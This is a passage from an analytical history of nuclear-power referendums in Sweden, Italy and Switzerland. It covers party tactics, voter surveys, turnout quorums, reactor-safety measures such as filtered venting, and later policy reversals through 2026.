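The parties began with two alternatives. One was close to what became Line 3. The other, supported by the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives, was to build twelve reactors and phase them out at a pace that suited the economy. So the pro-nuclear side had promised an eventual phase-out before it split in two.

According to Lofstedt, the Social Democrats then decided not to share an option with the Conservatives, the party of business. Their Norwegian counterparts had warned them against it. In Norway's 1972 referendum on joining the European Common Market, Social Democrats and Conservatives had campaigned for the same answer, and many Social Democratic voters had voted Conservative afterwards. The Swedish Social Democrats therefore created Line 2 by adding clauses that the Conservatives could not accept.

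Folkkampanjen instead claims that public opinion clearly favoured a quick stop as the vote approached, and that the Social Democrats added another slow option to split the vote. It cites no poll, and Holmberg and Hedberg found that pro-nuclear opinion had pulled ahead during the autumn of 1979, before parliament fixed the three alternatives in January. Holmberg and Hedberg agree that the split was tactical. They write that the Social Democrats and Conservatives both wanted to avoid a joint option and thought two pro-nuclear alternatives would do better than one against a single anti-nuclear alternative. The Centre Party and the Communists voted against the arrangement in parliament and lost.

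Splitting a vote normally hurts the side with two options, and here it left Line 3 almost in first place. The tactic could help the pro-nuclear side only if Line 2 attracted people who would otherwise have chosen Line 3, such as Social Democrats who disliked reactors but would not vote with the Conservatives. Some voters certainly did this, as many Social Democratic supporters who opposed nuclear power in 1979 voted for Line 2 and then went back to opposing it. But Line 3 won 38.7 percent of the vote against 58.0 percent for Lines 1 and 2 combined. To tie with a single slow phase-out option, it would have needed 9.65 percent of all voters to switch to it, or about one in four of those who chose Line 2. The three-way ballot may have helped the pro-nuclear parties, but the evidence does not show an effect that large.

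Promising a phase-out also helped parties that did not want an early one. Holmberg and Hedberg write that Line 2 deliberately combined two messages, for nuclear power in the coming decades and against it in the long run, which held a divided Social Democratic party together. The Conservatives, in their view, never really supported a phase-out. With opinion evenly split a few months after Three Mile Island, both parties probably thought that promising nuclear power for ever would lose votes. Promising to end it some day required little of them, since all twelve reactors could run first. As a result, Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option on the ballot.

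### How party loyalty shaped the vote

The best evidence on the voters comes from a survey by the political scientist Sören Holmberg and Statistics Sweden, the official statistics agency. According to the *Referendum study 1980* catalogue, the researchers telephoned a sample of 1,971 people aged 18 to 80 between 21 January and 10 February, interviewed them between 25 February and 16 March, and sent them a questionnaire after the vote. The wider project reached about 5,500 people in several samples.

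The table, from Holmberg and Hedberg, shows how each party's supporters voted, in percent. The last three columns give the percentage for nuclear power minus the percentage against it.

| Supporters of | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Blank | Balance 1979 | Balance 1980 | Balance 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | 2 | 6 | 90 | 2 | −60 | −58 | −58 |
| Social Democrats | 5 | 74 | 19 | 2 | +18 | +28 | +7 |
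| Centre Party | 4 | 4 | 90 | 2 | −72 | −68 | −65 |
| Liberals | 21 | 45 | 28 | 6 | −2 | +24 | −12 |
| Conservatives | 67 | 13 | 17 | 3 | +30 | +57 | +30 |
| Christian Democrats | 9 | 9 | 77 | 5 | −50 | −66 | −70 |
| All | 18.9 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 3.3 | −5 | +9 | −6 |

About three quarters of voters chose the line that their own party supported. Most knew which line that was; just after the campaign, 86 percent could name the Social Democrats' line and 90 percent the Centre Party's. The Liberals had the least distinct position and the most trouble keeping their supporters together.

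Voters may share their party's view of reactors because the party persuaded them, or because they chose a party that already agreed with them. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers followed the same individuals over time. Among those who changed their minds about nuclear power between the 1979 election and the referendum, between 71 and about 80 percent, depending on the calculation, moved towards their party's position. In the election studies of the 1980s, only about 40 percent of those who changed their minds moved towards their party's position.

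The last columns of the table support this. Liberal supporters moved from an even split to a clear pro-nuclear majority, then within two years were mostly against nuclear power. Conservatives and Social Democrats also became more favourable by the time of the referendum and less so afterwards. The parties had largely stopped campaigning on the subject by then, and Holmberg and Hedberg suggest that opinion returned to normal once the pressure eased. If so, Swedes voted when opinion was unusually favourable to nuclear power. The balance of opinion was slightly against it in 1979 and 1982, and in favour only in the year of the referendum.

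Most of this persuasion took place in the autumn of 1979. During the formal campaign, from January to March, many people switched lines, but each line's total support hardly changed. *Time* described posters and lapel buttons all over the country and reported that the largest newspaper, *Expressen*, complained of "overkill" and wanted the vote over with.

None of this shows which arguments voters found convincing. A Social Democrat who followed Palme may have trusted his judgment of the danger, cared about jobs, or simply wanted the party to win. Still, party influence on this scale makes it hard to treat the 58 percent as millions of independent judgments about reactor risk.

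Living near a reactor had no simple effect either. The Christian Science Monitor reported a pro-nuclear vote close to the plants, which observers attributed partly to jobs. The county results in Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* are more mixed. In Malmöhus, the southern county that contained the Barsebäck plant, Line 3 received only 24.9 percent, its worst result in the country. But in Uppsala, Kalmar and Halland, the counties of Sweden's three other nuclear plants, Line 3 did slightly better than its national average. Its best result came from the island of Gotland, which had no reactor. A county is much larger than the neighbourhood of a plant, so workers and their families may well have voted as the newspaper described.

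### What the safety inquiry found

Directly after Three Mile Island, the government appointed an expert Committee on Reactor Safety, which reported in 1979, before the referendum. The Swedish Ministry of Industry's *Stipulations for continued permission* (1981), a set of government and regulatory documents, quotes its main findings. The committee judged that the existing containments, the steel and concrete structures around the reactors, gave considerable protection even in major accidents, but it thought Sweden could further reduce the risk of severe damage to the environment. It recommended a decision in principle to limit releases, giving priority to preventing long-term contamination of land and to reactors near large cities.

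One proposal was filtered venting. If a reactor loses all cooling, steam and gas can build up inside the containment until it breaks and releases a large part of the radioactive material. A vent would open before then and lead the gas through a filter, keeping the release small and controlled. The committee did not know enough to choose a design, so it asked for research that would allow the government to decide by the end of 1981.

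The regulator and the reactor owners began this research in February 1980, a month before the vote. FILTRA's *Filtered Atmospheric Venting of LWR Containments* (1981), their first progress report, outlines a system for a plant like Barsebäck. A disc in a pipe would burst after the pressure exceeded the containment's design pressure of about 0.5 megapascals, but before it reached about 0.65, when the structure might be damaged. The gas would flow into an underground chamber filled with 10,000 cubic metres of crushed rock, roughly the volume of the containment, where the steam would condense. A pool of water would then trap more of the radioactive particles. The system would have to work for the first 24 hours without anyone operating it.

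A filtered vent reduces the harm from an accident that is already severe, so it does not lower the core damage frequency. In October 1981, the government made filtered venting a condition of Barsebäck's licences. At least 99.9 percent of every radioactive substance in the core, apart from the noble gases, had to stay in the containment or the filter. The government later explained that with releases this small, people living near a plant would not have to leave permanently even if the core melted. Barsebäck had its system in 1985, and the other plants had theirs by 1988.

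Carl Axel Petri, the energy minister, justified the requirement by saying that the risk of a large release was "already extremely small" but that he wanted to reduce it further, even at considerable cost to the owners. Experts had estimated the risk, and Petri decided that it was still larger than Sweden should accept, especially near cities. The referendum was supposed to settle this kind of judgment, but the government was making it afterwards, reactor by reactor.

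The inquiry probably did little to change the vote. Politicians were debating its questions about how large the risk was and how far it could be reduced. But on polling day nobody yet knew whether the filters would work, and the CIA noted that a report on better safety measures would reach parliament only in April, after the referendum. The survey figures also count against a large effect. In those months, supporters of the Liberals and Conservatives became much more favourable to nuclear power, Centre Party and Communist supporters barely moved, and Christian Democrats became more hostile. If the committee's conclusions had reassured the public in general, supporters of every party should have become less worried.

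Nuclear waste disposal was also still in dispute. A law of the late 1970s allowed owners to load new reactors only if they could show how they would safely store the spent fuel or the waste from reprocessing it. Folkkampanjen claims that the government had agreed to accept the industry's storage plan if Lines 1 and 2 together beat Line 3. If this is true, the vote settled a technical question that was not on the ballot. The CIA memorandum casts some doubt on this claim, because it describes waste disposal as a problem that the government still had to resolve before it could license the later reactors.

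### From a closing date to new reactors

In June 1980, parliament decided to use all twelve reactors and to close the last of them by 2010. Every party except the Conservatives accepted the 2010 deadline, which had not appeared on the ballot. According to Lofstedt, it roughly matched the expected lifetime of the newest reactors. The owners could write off their investment over 25 years, so in theory the phase-out would cost them little.

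Six more reactors entered service between 1980 and 1985, and nuclear power's share of Swedish electricity rose from about a quarter to nearly half. Electricity became cheaper, and households installed electric heating in large numbers, although Line 2 had promised measures against it. Household electricity use grew by about 5 percent a year through the 1980s, and the spread of electric heating made the promised reactor closures more expensive.

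The Chernobyl accident shifted opinion against nuclear power by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the spring of 1988, parliament scheduled the first closures, one reactor at Barsebäck in 1995 and one at Ringhals in 1996. According to Vattenfall, Birgitta Dahl, the Social Democratic minister for energy and the environment, called the decision "irrevocable". In August 1989, two leaders of the trade union federation, Stig Malm and Rune Molin, warned that early closures would at least double electricity prices and cause job losses. Five months later, Molin took over as energy minister. A three-party agreement in 1991 scrapped both closure dates.

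In 1997, parliament dropped the 2010 deadline too, but decided to close Barsebäck, which lay close to both Malmö and Copenhagen. Barsebäck was the first plant to close, although it had also been the first to receive filtered venting and Line 3 had received its weakest support in that county. The first reactor shut down on 30 November 1999 and the second in 2005. By then the public no longer wanted closures. In a 2004 poll that Holmberg and Hedberg cite, 60 percent called closing the second reactor a bad thing and 29 percent a good one.

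Opinion on the whole phase-out had also turned. In 1986, just after Chernobyl, 75 percent of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power in the long run and 13 percent wanted to keep using it. In 2008 the figures were 31 and 51 percent. Four centre-right parties, including the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats, agreed in 2009 to end the phase-out, and parliament repealed it in 2010, the year the last reactor should have closed. The new law allowed up to ten new reactors to replace old ones on existing sites. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party (the former Communists) voted against it, but in 2016 the Social Democrats and Greens, then in government, agreed to keep the replacement rule.

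Holmberg and Hedberg argue that the parties led public opinion in the 1970s, but that in later decades members of parliament slowly followed their voters towards nuclear power. Politicians therefore did not defy the public when they reversed the phase-out. But Sweden held no second referendum on the reversal, whereas Austrian politicians had thought they needed one before they could start the Zwentendorf plant.

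The government is now paying for new reactors. In June 2026 it decided that the state would take 60 percent of Videberg Kraft, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The company plans to build three small reactors from the British manufacturer Rolls-Royce near Ringhals, with a total capacity of more than 1,400 megawatts. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026), a Finnish news report, cites estimates of around 40 billion euros, although nobody yet knows the final cost. The European Commission still has to approve the state aid, which the government expects to happen in late 2027, and full construction would follow. The energy minister, Ebba Busch, leads the Christian Democrats, who campaigned for Line 3 in 1980. She justified the plan by pointing to rising demand for electricity and the danger of depending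 on the weather or on foreign powers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors*.

Another company, Blykalla, asked in August 2026 for approval of a nuclear plant at Untra, in the municipality of Tierp, according to the government offices' announcement *Ännu en ansökan om etablering av ny kärnkraft* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). The 2010 rules would have excluded Untra because it is not one of the four old reactor sites. The day Blykalla applied, the government also received another request for state financing, from a newly formed company.

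The Social Democrats won the most votes in the September 2026 election but could not form a government. The Centre Party, which had ended Sweden's nuclear consensus in 1973, had promised to support them, but on 29 November it joined the Conservatives, Christian Democrats and Liberals instead. The four parties declared, "The planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue" (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026).

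Investors have reason to wonder how long this policy will last. On 3 December 2026, a government inquiry proposed that the state compensate owners if a political decision forces their reactors to close, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut* (2026).

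## Italy 1987 and 2011: votes to repeal nuclear laws

Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987 and again in June 2011, and both times large majorities repealed laws that helped the state or companies build reactors. The first vote came eighteen months after the Chernobyl accident, and the second came three months after a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted. Italian governments, not the referendums, closed the country's plants between 1987 and 1990, and in September 2026 parliament passed a law meant to bring reactors back.

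### How Chernobyl moved the parties

In March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, the Italian parliament adopted an energy plan that called for more nuclear capacity. According to *Nuclear Power in Italy*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, two large reactors had been under construction since 1982 at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north of Rome. The state electricity company, ENEL, also planned six reactors of a single standard design, each of about 1,000 megawatts.

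The small Radical Party had been calling for a referendum on nuclear power since the late 1970s. Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, in a 2011 article for the Environment & Society Portal, writes that only fear of the radioactive cloud gave the idea enough political support. Environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and several left-wing parties organised the campaign. The Socialists, in government, and the Communists, in opposition, had traditionally favoured nuclear power but now backed repeal. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in the government, feared losing votes and told their supporters to follow their consciences.

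Hardenberg suggests that most parties stopped trying to weigh the risks and benefits of nuclear power and chose immediate political gain. That would explain why the Communists and Socialists dropped a long-held policy within months, even though no Italian reactor shared Chernobyl's design. But a party could also have changed its mind for a good reason. Chernobyl showed that an accident could contaminate food and soil more than a thousand kilometres away, which matters for how much risk a country should accept even if its own reactors are less likely to fail.

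### What the 1987 ballot asked

Local resistance had held up the Italian programme for years. ENEL announced in 1966 that it wanted 12,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. By then, it had finished only one more plant, the 850-megawatt reactor at Caorso, near Piacenza. Opposition had driven two planned reactors out of Molise, in the south, and local governments in Lombardy and Piedmont then resisted them too. To deal with such resistance, the state had acquired the power to impose sites and money to win local acceptance of them. Campaigners targeted both, as well as ENEL's business abroad.

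The anti-nuclear network WISE summarises the three questions. Voters could repeal:

- the rule that let CIPE, a committee of ministers for economic planning, choose the site of a nuclear plant if the region had not chosen one within the legal time limit (80.6 percent voted Yes);
- the payments to municipalities where nuclear or coal plants were to be built (79.7 percent);
- the rule that let ENEL join international agreements to build and run nuclear plants (71.9 percent).

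Turnout was 65.1 percent, comfortably above the quorum of half the electorate.

Under the siting rule, a region that missed the deadline for choosing a reactor site lost the decision to ministers in Rome. After the repeal, a region could keep a reactor out by not choosing a site, but it could still choose one. The payments question covered coal plants as well as nuclear ones, so people who disliked coal, or who thought the payments were bribes, could vote Yes whatever they thought of reactors.

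The rule on foreign projects mattered because ENEL owned a third of the company behind Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt French reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. Repealing this rule was the least popular of the three proposals, by almost eight percentage points. Evidently some Italians did not want their government to impose reactors on Italian regions but did not mind ENEL owning part of one in France. They probably objected more to living near a plant, or to how the state chose sites, than to nuclear power itself.

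None of the three questions let voters call for the closure of every Italian reactor. Even after three Yes votes, ENEL could lawfully have kept its plants running, finished Montalto di Castro and ordered new reactors for any region that would accept them. This was largely because voters could only repeal existing provisions, so the organisers had to look for ones whose removal would hinder the nuclear programme.

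### Who closed the plants

The closures came from a series of government decisions over the next three years. Latina, a British-designed plant south of Rome, closed in December 1987, and the government stopped work on the first of the six standard reactors, at Trino in Piedmont. From 1988, the national energy plan allowed no nuclear projects except research into "intrinsically safe" reactors. The government then converted the nearly complete Montalto di Castro plant into a conventional power station. In July 1990, it decided to shut Caorso and the older plant at Trino permanently.

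Italy also completed a reactor that never ran, as Austria had at Zwentendorf. ENEL and the national nuclear research agency had spent two decades developing an Italian reactor type called CIRENE, and ordered a 40-megawatt prototype in 1972. The builders finished it in 1988, after the referendum.

These decisions went much further than the law required. Hardenberg attributes them to the scale of the opposition, which seems right. After a majority of four to one, and with most of the large parties already on the winning side, hardly anyone in power had a reason to interpret the result narrowly. Still, the broad interpretation was the government's. The vote took longer to affect Superphénix, the one existing project that voters had addressed directly. ENEL kept its share until July 1998, more than ten years after Italians had repealed its right to enter such agreements.

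Claudio Scajola, the economic development minister who wanted to revive nuclear power, called the closures a "€50 billion mistake" in 2008, and the World Nuclear Association blames the phase-out for Italy's high electricity prices. Losing the plants that closed cannot account for much of those prices. Caorso and Trino had a combined capacity of about 1,120 megawatts. Running 80 percent of the time, they would produce about 7.8 terawatt-hours a year, less than 3 percent of the 285 terawatt-hours Italy used in 2024. Adding both Montalto reactors would bring the figure to about 8 percent. A large effect on prices would have to come from reactors that Italy might have built later, and nobody can know how many there would have been, how much they would have cost, or whether local opposition would have stopped ENEL from building them.

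The nuclear regulator in 1987 was a safety directorate inside ENEA, the national energy research agency. The directorate was formally independent, but ENEA had grown out of a committee created to develop and promote nuclear power, and it ran its own fuel plants. The regulator assessed particular reactors, none of which was on the ballot. The closest thing to an official judgment of the whole programme came from a National Conference on Energy, which the authorities held in 1987 because of Chernobyl and which generally favoured continuing. A voter could agree with the conference about safety and still vote Yes, because they wanted regions to decide where reactors were built.

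### The revival of 2008 and the petition against it

Parliament began to loosen the restrictions in 2004, when a new energy law again allowed joint ventures with foreign companies in nuclear plants. In May 2008, Silvio Berlusconi's new government promised to start building reactors in Italy within five years. A law of July 2009 made nuclear power central to energy policy, and the government wanted it to supply a quarter of the country's electricity by 2030. ENEL and the French company EDF formed a joint venture to study at least four reactors of 1,650 megawatts each. They hoped to license the first site in 2011, begin construction in 2015 and start the first reactor in 2020.

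The government also brought back payments to host communities. Under a draft decree of January 2010, these communities would receive 3,000 euros per megawatt a year during construction and 40 cents per megawatt-hour once a plant was running. For one of the planned reactors, that comes to about 5 million euros a year in either phase. The southern regions of Puglia, Campania and Basilicata passed laws against nuclear plants on their territory, but the Constitutional Court struck these down in November 2010.

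By then Antonio Di Pietro, the leader of the opposition party Italia dei Valori, had launched a petition for a repeal vote. His party was also collecting signatures against a law that excused the prime minister and other ministers from attending their criminal trials. In January 2011, the Constitutional Court ruled that the nuclear question could go to the voters. A yes vote would cancel about 70 provisions that the government had introduced over three years to make new plants possible, but would not affect the plans for a nuclear waste repository.

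After the Fukushima accident on 11 March, the government announced a moratorium on its nuclear plans, lasting two years according to WISE, and hoped this would make the referendum unnecessary. Parliament later replaced the contested provisions. The new text shelved the programme so that the government could gather more evidence on safety, and provided for a new national energy strategy that did not rule out reactors. Berlusconi had openly explained the purpose in April, saying that a vote so soon after the accident would have made nuclear power impossible in Italy for many years and that he wanted public opinion to calm down first.

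Italian law generally cancels a repeal vote if parliament removes the disputed rules beforehand, because nothing is left to repeal. But the Constitutional Court ruled in 1978 that if the replacement keeps the substance of the old law, the referendum goes ahead and applies to the new text. Otherwise, a government could avoid any referendum by changing a few words and restoring the old policy later.

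The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, decides whether the substance of a law has changed. On 1 June 2011, it ruled that the vote had to take place and applied the question to the new provisions. The Constitutional Court let the revised question stand on 7 June, five days before the polls opened. Both courts were judging whether parliament had given up the policy or only postponed it, and Berlusconi's explanation probably did not help his side.

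On 12 and 13 June 2011, 94.05 percent voted for repeal on a turnout of 54.79 percent. Berlusconi told reporters before the polls closed that Italy would have to "say goodbye to nuclear power". ENEL withdrew from the new reactor project at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2012, after the estimated cost had risen to 8.5 billion euros, and got back the 613 million euros it had put in.

### Why opponents of repeal stayed at home

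No Italian referendum between 1995 and 2011 reached the quorum. People who wanted to keep a law had learned that they could do so by not voting.

In an imaginary electorate of 1,000 people, 450 want to repeal a law, 250 want to keep it and 300 never vote. If both sides turn out, 700 people vote and repeal wins by 450 to 250. If the 250 stay at home, turnout is 45 percent, so the vote is void and the law survives even though more people want to repeal it than keep it.

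Staying at home defeats repeal unless its supporters make up more than half of the whole electorate, in which case voting No would also fail. Opponents who act together therefore never do worse by staying away. But the boycott fails if too few of them join. If only 125 of the 250 opponents stay at home, 575 people vote, the result is valid, and repeal wins with 78 percent. At least 200 of the 250 have to stay at home to bring turnout down to half.

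A boycott might have changed one result in 1987. If all the No voters had stayed at home and everyone else had acted as they did, turnout would still have been at least 52.5 percent on the siting rule and at least 51.9 percent on the payments, so both repeals would have stood. On ENEL's foreign projects, turnout could have fallen as low as 46.8 percent, below the quorum. The exact figure depends on the number of blank ballots, which count towards turnout.

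In 2011, several ministers joined Berlusconi's call for a boycott. World Nuclear News reported that representatives of leading universities and scientific institutions asked voters not to fill in the nuclear ballot. Anyone who followed this advice by putting a blank paper in the box helped make the vote valid, since only refusing the paper counts as staying away. WISE, whose account is partisan, describes almost no media coverage of the referendum and a huge volunteer effort to publicise it, with flags on balconies, stickers on buses and cyclists calling people to the polls along the coast. Both sides evidently thought that turnout would decide the matter.

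The 94 percent vote for repeal is therefore a poor measure of opinion, because most of the people who wanted reactors had been told to stay at home. Shares of the whole electorate are more useful. Of all eligible Italians, 50.9 percent voted for repeal, 3.2 percent voted against, and about 45 percent did not vote. Even if every absentee had voted No, repeal would have won by about 51 to 48. Few referendums produce a majority of all eligible voters, as this one narrowly did.

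### Water, Berlusconi and the turnout

It is unclear whether as many Italians would have voted in 2011 if nuclear power had been the only question. They also received ballots on the privatisation of water services, on water charges and on the law that excused ministers from attending their trials. Turnout was about 54.8 percent on all four questions, so nearly everyone who went to vote took every ballot, and we cannot tell from the figures which subject brought them.

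Turnout on the nuclear question in 2011 exceeded the quorum by 4.8 percentage points, or roughly one in eleven of those who took part. It seems quite possible that this many people came only to vote on water or trials and voted on reactors because they were there, in which case the nuclear question would have failed if held alone. Water charges affect every household, and the law on trials was widely understood to protect Berlusconi, whose coalition had just done badly in local elections. But Fukushima had been in the news for three months, and some of Berlusconi's supporters who would otherwise have voted for repeal probably stayed at home out of loyalty to him.

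Di Pietro's remarks show how hard it was to separate the subjects. World Nuclear News quotes him as saying that people should not read too much politics into the outcome, since Italians had answered concrete questions whichever party they supported. WISE reports that he also called for Berlusconi's resignation at his press conference after the vote.

### A safety agency with nothing to license

By 2011 Italy had a different nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Agency. The law of July 2009 created it, with staff from ENEA and the national environmental institute, because the government wanted a separate body to license its new plants. Its head, the cancer surgeon Umberto Veronesi, had been in office only a few months. No company had yet applied to build a reactor at a particular site, so the agency had no safety report to review and no finding to give the public.

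Veronesi said after the result that he was glad of the high turnout and accepted the decision, but thought it "a grave error" to face future energy shortages without nuclear power. He feared that Italian research would stop and that the country would become a "tourist appendix to the advanced world". These are opinions about energy and industry, and a citizen could fairly wonder how strict a regulator would be if its head wanted the plants so much. The government abolished the agency in December 2011.

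So voters had no expert assessment of a proposed Italian reactor in either year, partly because of timing. The 2011 vote came at the very start of a programme, before anyone had spent much on it, so the argument about wasted money that Austrians had heard in 1978 hardly applied. Because the vote came so early, people had to judge reactors in general, mostly by what they had seen of Fukushima.

### How long a repeal binds parliament

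Article 75 of the constitution does not state how long parliament must respect a repeal, but the Constitutional Court has worked out a limit in its rulings. The most relevant here, number 199 of 2012, concerned another repeal approved in the same ballot. In August 2011, two months after the vote, the government brought back much of the repealed law on privatising local public services, and the court struck the new rules down.

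The limit on parliament is loose. In the passage of the ruling that the present government quotes, it applies only if neither the political situation nor the facts have changed since the repeal, and the passage sets no number of years. A newly elected parliament with a different majority could presumably claim that the political situation had changed. The 1987 repeals had lost their practical effect well before the ruling. ENEL regained its freedom to invest in nuclear plants abroad in 2004, and the payments to host communities returned in 2010, both without a referendum.

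In the explanatory report to its nuclear bill, *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (Camera dei deputati, 2025), Giorgia Meloni's government argues that the old referendums are no legal obstacle because today's "sustainable" nuclear power is not technologically comparable with the kind Italy gave up. It points to advanced third-generation reactors, the fourth generation it hopes will follow, and small modular reactors, which would be built in series in factories and assembled on site.

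The comparison works for 1987, when all of Italy's plants were first or second generation, but not well for 2011. The large French reactors that ENEL and EDF planned to build then were already advanced third generation, and Italians voted against the programme that included them. Small modular reactors are a newer idea, but they also split atoms and leave radioactive waste. Experts and organisations raised this with a parliamentary inquiry, along with the cost per unit of capacity and the difficulty of finding sites in a country prone to earthquakes, floods and landslides, according to the lower house's research dossier *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (Camera dei deputati, 2026).

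To meet the court's test, the government probably does not need to argue that the new reactors are different. Italy has held three general elections since 2011, and its dependence on foreign energy has become a far more pressing concern. Either change would be enough. The argument is more useful politically, because it lets the government revive nuclear power without telling voters that they were wrong.

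### The law of 2026 and the talk of another vote

The lower house passed the bill on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. It is an enabling law, so parliament sets the aims and principles and the government writes the rules by decree. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law does not authorise a power plant or name a site. The decrees will cover which reactor types Italy allows, how it chooses sites and licenses plants, and what it does with the waste. The government has 12 months from the law's entry into force to issue them and another 24 to make corrections, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega*.

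Local consent, the subject of two of the 1987 questions, is still unsettled. The law provides for consultation and for compensation, including money, for areas that host a plant. When the government asked the regions for their opinion in July 2025, most were in favour on condition that the decrees would need their agreement. Sardinia, Tuscany and Umbria were against. Italy has also failed for years to build a national repository for its existing radioactive waste, because none of the places that qualify will take it.

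The bill's report also provides for a new independent authority for nuclear safety, so Italy is again creating a regulator along with a nuclear programme. In the government's scenarios, nuclear plants would meet between 11 and 22 percent of electricity demand by 2050. Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, the environment and energy minister, hopes for the first plants in 2033 or 2034. The environmental organisations Greenpeace, Legambiente, WWF and Kyoto Club called the law an empty box.

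On 23 November 2026, Pichetto Fratin promised to submit all the decrees to the prime minister's office within 10 to 15 days, according to Radiocor's *Nucleare*. Parliamentary committees and the regions would then give their opinions on them. Three days later, he said the decrees were still on the way, according to Italpress' *Pichetto "Presto i decreti attuativi sul nucleare, sul gas Italia al sicuro"* (2026).

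The minister has taken several positions on another referendum. Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026) reported that in early June he told *Corriere della Sera* he was not afraid of one and could explain that there was nothing to fear. Ten days later he expected a vote in 2028 or 2029, according to a short item in Zazoom's *Nucleare Pichetto* (2026). By 13 July he did not foresee one and said that it "would be absurd", according to QdS's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026). Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former Green environment minister, called for a new vote on the fifteenth anniversary of the 2011 referendum, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026). This has apparently not yet led to a signature drive.

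Opponents could not force a quick vote. Nobody may file a request for a repeal vote during the last year of a parliament or in the six months after an election is called. The present parliament's last year began in October 2026, so a vote on the nuclear law cannot happen before 2028, and 2029 is more likely. Waiting may help opponents, because the enabling law contains few concrete rules to repeal and the decrees will contain many.

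The quorum is a harder problem for opponents of nuclear power, because more than half of the electorate must vote. In a 2023 Savanta poll cited by the World Nuclear Association, 39 percent of Italians supported nuclear energy and 36 percent opposed it. If those figures still held and every opponent voted, a boycott by everyone else would keep turnout well below the quorum. Opponents would need about one in seven Italians to turn out from among the undecided or the supporters of nuclear power. In June 2025, turnout was only about 30 percent for five repeal questions on employment and citizenship.

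## Switzerland 1979 to 1990: votes on who may license a reactor and on a building stop

Between February 1979 and September 1990, the Swiss voted on five proposals on nuclear power. They accepted a law that gave parliament the decision on new plants and, later, a ten-year moratorium on building them. They rejected a local veto over new reactors, a permanent ban on them, and a phase-out. Four of the five were popular initiatives, so opponents of nuclear power could draft the rules themselves.

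Much of the conflict was about a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, on the Rhine near Basel. The company Motor-Columbus received a site permit for it in 1969, and opponents occupied the land for almost two months in 1975, according to Caretti's *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (2025), a political chronicle. By early 1979, Switzerland had three working reactors, two at Beznau and one at Mühleberg. A fourth, at Gösgen, was almost ready to start, and a fifth was under construction at Leibstadt. Companies planned three more, at Kaiseraugst, Graben and Verbois.

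### A veto for the neighbours

In May 1976, a cross-party committee handed in an initiative with more than 120,000 signatures. The full text is in *Volksabstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979*, the booklet that the government (the Federal Council, or Bundesrat) sent to voters. Under the initiative, Parliament would license each plant for at most 25 years, and only after local votes. Voters in the host and adjoining municipalities, counted together, would have to consent, and so would the voters of each canton with territory within 30 kilometres of the plant. The plans for protecting the population in a disaster would have to be public at least six months before the first of these votes.

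The initiative also covered existing plants, which would have to close unless parliament licensed them within three years. Those already running or under construction on 1 June 1975 would not need local consent. Parliament would have to shut down any plant, without compensation, if protecting people and the environment required it. Operators would be liable for all damage, and victims could claim for at least 90 years.

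The government objected first that electricity was a national task. It argued that some cantons could not generate their own and relied on others to accept power stations, yet the initiative would let a single municipality or a neighbouring canton block a plant. This was right about cantons but not quite right about municipalities, because the text pooled the host municipality's votes with those of its neighbours.

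The government's second objection was to how local votes would be counted. The initiative required the consent of "those entitled to vote", which the government took to mean a majority of all eligible voters, not just of those who voted. In a region with 10,000 eligible voters, a plant would then need 5,001 Yes votes. That would be 83 percent of the vote if 6,000 people took part, and if only 5,000 did, the plant would be rejected even if they all voted Yes. Everyone who stayed at home would have counted against the reactor, whereas in Italy opponents of a repeal have to organise a boycott to benefit from low turnout. The government pointed out that a constitutional article on environmental protection, which Swiss voters accepted by 12 to 1 in 1971, would have failed under this rule. It concluded that the initiative would make nuclear power practically impossible.

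The initiative's supporters and the government also disagreed about liability, which Swiss law limited to 200 million francs for a nuclear power plant. The government replied that every Western country had some limit. It also claimed that the 1959 Atomic Energy Act already secured the level of safety the supporters wanted, and promised that a revised act, passed by parliament in October 1978, would meet their justified concerns without the initiative's drawbacks.

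Menzi's *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke* (2010) describes the campaign as one of the fiercest and most expensive in Switzerland in the 1970s. Critics said that the government's booklet did little to help people form an objective opinion, and that publicly owned electricity companies should not spend so heavily on one side. The Social Democrats supported the initiative, but Willi Ritschard, a Social Democrat in the government, campaigned against it. Events abroad helped the government. The revolution in Iran had stopped the country's oil exports, and the price of heating oil in Switzerland had risen 70 percent in two months, according to *Swiss poll rejects N-power curbs* (1979), a Reuters report in The Press.

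On 18 February 1979, the initiative won 48.8 percent of the vote and 9 of the 23 cantonal votes, so it missed both the popular and the cantonal majority it needed. Basel-Stadt voted 69 percent Yes. Aargau, which contained Beznau, Leibstadt and Kaiseraugst, voted only 35 percent Yes. Within Aargau, the area around the planned Kaiseraugst plant clearly accepted the initiative, while the municipalities that hosted existing or half-built plants clearly rejected it. People in Zwentendorf had also voted for the plant already built there.

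### The voters who meant the opposite

Within ten days of the vote, researchers interviewed a sample of voters in German- and French-speaking Switzerland for GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979* (1979), a report from a Swiss society for social research and the University of Bern. They asked people how they had voted and why, and then how far they agreed with a list of arguments for and against the initiative. Some people who had voted No explained that they were against nuclear plants.

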